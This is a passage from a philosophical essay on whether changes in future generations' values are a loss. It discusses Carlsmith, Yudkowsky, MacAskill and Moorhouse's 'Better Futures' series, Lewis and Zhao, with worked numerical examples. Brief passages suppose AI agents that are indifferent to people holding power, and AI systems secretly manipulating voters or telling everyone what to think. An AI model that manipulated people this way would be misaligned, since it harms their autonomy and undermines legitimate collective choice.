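How fragile value is depends on how its components combine. Suppose a society divides 100 units of effort between friendship and knowledge, and we measure value by multiplying the two amounts. The best division is 50 and 50, which scores 2,500. Descendants who care somewhat more about friendship might choose 60 and 40, which scores 2,400, or 96 per cent of the maximum. Descendants who care only about friendship would choose 100 and 0, which scores 0. If we added the amounts instead, all three choices would score 100. So when we multiply, a change of emphasis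 may reduce value very little even though losing one component completely would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith notes Grace's related point that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific kinds of small change.

Carlsmith mainly asks why the argument should count against only AIs. Some of his friends approve of the repeated bliss that Yudkowsky considers worthless. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, agree on most everyday matters with negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might leave it empty. People might converge if they reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

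The argument even applies to a person's own future. Reading a book or falling in love may change someone's values slightly, and if small differences in values are disastrous, she should trust only her present self with power. This is the most extreme form of the present-preference rule. Carlsmith uses this conclusion to show where the assumptions lead unless we modify them. He does not accept it, and he says that Yudkowsky does not either.

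He suggests that much of the danger depends on assuming an agent with total control. People have never shared exactly the same values, and they live together partly because laws, incentives and limits on power prevent anyone from imposing her ideal on everyone else. If later people disagreed with us but nobody could impose a single ideal, we would have less reason to fear their disagreement.

But dividing power among many agents is not enough, because the agents could all be AIs that disagree with one another but are indifferent to people. Carlsmith concludes that agents with good values need enough power to protect those values, which is much less than complete control. This addresses the fear of domination better than the fear of gradual change, because even a society that divides power perfectly can lose interest in something its ancestors loved.

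### MacAskill and Moorhouse on the best futures

Most of these arguments compare a changed future with one that keeps present values. MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures* (2025), partly co-written with Fin Moorhouse, instead asks how close humanity will come to the best future it could achieve. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, one of the co-written essays, argues that there is more to gain from improving the futures in which humanity survives if only a narrow range of futures is close to the best. In that case, a future could be free and pleasant and still fall far short of the best.

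In the example, suppose the best achievable future would score 100 on some correct scale, while a future that preserves our values would score 10 and one in which they change would score 3. Keeping our values would prevent a loss of 7 points, but fixing them permanently could mean missing out on 90. Someone who accepts this view should worry less about whether later people resemble us and more about whether they can still improve.

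Even if very few possible futures are near-best, people might still reach one by working out what is best and trying to bring it about. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by MacAskill and Moorhouse, points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers aimed at flight. To reach a near-best future in a similar way, most people would have to converge on accurate moral views and be motivated to act on them.

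The essay's summary, Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, gives several reasons to doubt that moral views will converge enough to produce such a future. If there is no moral truth, such convergence seems improbable because ethics has many "free parameters". Even hedonists, who care only about pleasure, would have to agree on exactly which experience is best. Convergence could also fail because competition shapes the future more than deliberate choice does, because false but catchy ideas spread, or because early decisions limit later generations' choices.

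People whose values never converge might still compromise. If one group cared most about family life on Earth and another about building new societies elsewhere, each could get most of what it wanted. Compromise is harder when both groups care about the same thing, for example when one wants every child to have parents and the other wants no child to depend on parents.

MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia", also the title of an essay by him that Forethought, the research organisation behind the "Better Futures" series, published in January 2026. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* describes viatopia as a temporary state of society from which people can guide themselves towards a near-best future without first settling on a narrow idea of it. Under this proposal, many changes in values are acceptable, and perhaps necessary, provided that people can still notice and correct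 mistakes. But calling something a mistake again requires a standard, and philosophers disagree about whether that standard can be independent of what anyone wants.

### Loss with and without moral truth

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever people think of them. A realist can say that a change in values is a loss if later people care less about what really matters, and an improvement if they care more. On this view, the ratings in the example are at most evidence about whether the change is a loss. Present people may rate the changed future at only +3 because they are attached to a kind of family that is no better than the alternatives, and its inhabitants may rate it at +12 because they have forgotten something important.

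Whether a realist should favour present or later values depends on how the values change. A realist who expects later generations to reason carefully and learn from experience should probably defer to them, just as Nagel's young man should defer to his older self if he expects to grow wiser. But if people adopt new values because those values are profitable, or because an AI company finds them easier to satisfy, a realist has little reason to expect the new values to be more accurate.

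Moral anti-realists deny that such an independent standard exists. A simple anti-realist view only restates the two rows of ratings. On this view, the change is a loss by present people's values and a gain by the values of people living in the changed future, and there is no further fact about which values are right.

Many anti-realists leave room for error by asking what people would value if they were better informed and had reflected carefully. Present people could then be mistaken about the changed future even if there were no moral truth. However, this helps only if careful reflection has a definite result. Yudkowsky argues that failed predictions correct false beliefs but do not correct basic values in the same way. If that is right, equally careful people might end up with different values, and the same person might reach different conclusions if they read the same books in a different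 order.

C. S. Lewis thought it would be disastrous if people with power over the future were anti-realists. In *The Abolition of Man*, which Carlsmith discusses in a second essay, Lewis imagines a generation that gains complete power over human nature and chooses the values of everyone after it. He calls the few people in control the "conditioners". Earlier teachers passed on moral standards that they thought bound them too, like old birds teaching young birds to fly. The conditioners recognise no such standards, so they shape people for purposes those people know nothing about, as a poultry-keeper does with chickens.

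Carlsmith agrees that if there is moral truth, losing sight of it would be terrible, but points out that Lewis's argument does not show that there is any. If there is none, believing in it would only make a tyrant harder to recognise. An anti-realist also does not have to be a cynic. If she could make herself love cruelty, she could refuse because she cares about the people she would then hurt. Lewis objects that she would then be judging her present values by those same values. Carlsmith accepts this and sees no confusion in it, because on an anti-realist view she has nothing else to judge by.

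### From no moral truth to judging by present values

It may seem that anti-realists should judge the future by present values. A reader commenting on *Which Of Your Origins Are You?* argues that our values may be accidents of biology and history, but they are ours, and we can apply them unchanged to a distant future even though we would have different values if we lived there.

That position is consistent. But according to the same comment, there is only a choice to make here and no truth to discover. If so, the absence of moral truth is no reason that anyone must judge by present values, because that requirement would itself be a standard independent of what people choose. An anti-realist who prefers to judge each generation by its own values is not making a mistake either.

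A better argument takes Williams's claim that people can only decide about their own lives from their present point of view and applies it to history. But people today, like the woman at 30, can care about letting others live as they like. Someone who loves family life may care enough about this to prefer the future in which values have changed.

"Judge by present values" can therefore mean that people should decide by everything they now care about, including their respect for those who disagree with them. It can also mean that they should rank futures by how closely later people's values resemble their own. Anti-realism may support the first reading, since on that view there is nothing else to decide by, but not the second. We can treat the +10 and +3 in the example as a final judgment only if they include everything present people care about.

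Present values may not cover very strange futures. Hanson points out that people acquire values detailed enough for the situations they are likely to face, and that most would hardly know what they wanted in a random situation. Philosophers usually fill such gaps by finding simple principles that fit our reactions to familiar cases. Zhao argues in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* that the most natural justification for seeking moral theories with virtues such as simplicity and explanatory depth presupposes moral realism, and that seeking such theories may have no justification if anti-realism is true.

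If Zhao is right, an anti-realist has less reason to trust an exact rating of a society unlike any she knows. She may be confident that a future of torture would be terrible, but have no definite attitude to one in which people merge their memories. Her row of the matrix would then have an empty cell, and she could not use the present-preference rule to rank that future. Zhao's argument would also weaken the case for fragile values, which assumes that people have, or should construct, a precise ranking of every possible world.

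### From a loss to a right to prevent it

If present people have considered all this and still prefer the preserved future by 7 points, they may regret the change in advance and argue against it. But that preference alone does not entitle them to fix the values of later people, just as a religious mother who would regret her daughter's loss of faith may not drug her to prevent it. They would also need to show that their methods are acceptable and that they have the authority to use them.

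Lewis thought that any deliberate influence on later people's values, without a shared moral law, was tyranny. That view would condemn ordinary parents too. Carlsmith replies that small children do not yet have settled values to respect, so their parents have to shape them to some extent. Adults also change one another's values through friendship, art and argument. If we left the future alone, chance, natural selection and other people would still shape it, and Carlsmith sees no reason in principle to prefer those influences.

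He also denies that people are less free because someone chose what kind of people would exist. If you create someone who loves joy, and correctly predict that he will use a powerful machine to make joy instead of paperclips, that person still deliberates and chooses. Nobody threatens or punishes him for considering paperclips. This seems right if a choice can be free even though it has causes. It implies that the people in the preserved future need not be slaves of the generation that chose their values.

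However, creating one generation with certain values would not fix those values for long. Its members would argue, travel and have children, and their values would drift. To prevent this drift, someone would have to control what each generation could read, teach or become. Those restrictions would apply to existing people, some of whom would object. Permanently fixing values is therefore much more like entering someone's house and altering her brain than choosing which button the boulder hits.

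Carlsmith thinks some coercive changes to people's values are permissible, such as shooting a Nazi with a dart that permanently makes him kind, if that is the only way to stop him from killing five children. The justification is that the Nazi is about to commit murder, so it would not cover someone who peacefully stacks paperclips in her garden. By the same reasoning, present people might be justified in building strong protections against murder or slavery into lasting institutions, but they would not be justified in making later people share their views about family life.

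Many people would add that we are glad our ancestors could not lock in their values. Like any argument from gladness, this is weak on its own, because people in a future that had kept our values would be glad too. An appeal to consistency works better. If we deny that people in 1700 had the authority to decide what we should care about, we need to explain why we have that authority over people in 2300. A realist might answer that our values are more accurate, but many people in 1700 would have said the same about theirs. An anti-realist could concede that our ancestors had as much reason to lock in their values as we have to lock in ours. That is consistent, but it gives later people no reason to accept the arrangement.

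Present people also have their own reason to hesitate, because they may be wrong about what they would want after careful reflection. Suppose they think there is a probability *p* that their ratings are reversed, so that the changed future deserves 10 and the preserved one 3. Locking in their values now has an expected score of 10(1 − *p*) + 3*p* = 10 − 7*p*. If they leave the choice open, and later people choose the better future with probability *q*, the expected score is 10*q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 3 + 7*q*, which is higher only if *q* is greater than 1 − *p*. On this calculation, people who are 80 per cent sure of their ratings should leave the choice open only if they think later people are more than 80 per cent likely to choose correctly.

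Uncertainty alone does not show that we should leave everything to our descendants, because they might choose badly, for example if AI systems tell everyone what to think. Carlsmith argues that our civilisation needs to become much wiser before it makes irrevocable choices about the long-term future, and that the process should also be fair, inclusive and politically legitimate. Present people can support such a process without deciding its outcome. For example, they could ban AI systems that secretly manipulate voters. They could also preserve records of how people live now, so that a later society that had given up close families could find out what it had lost and decide whether to bring them back.
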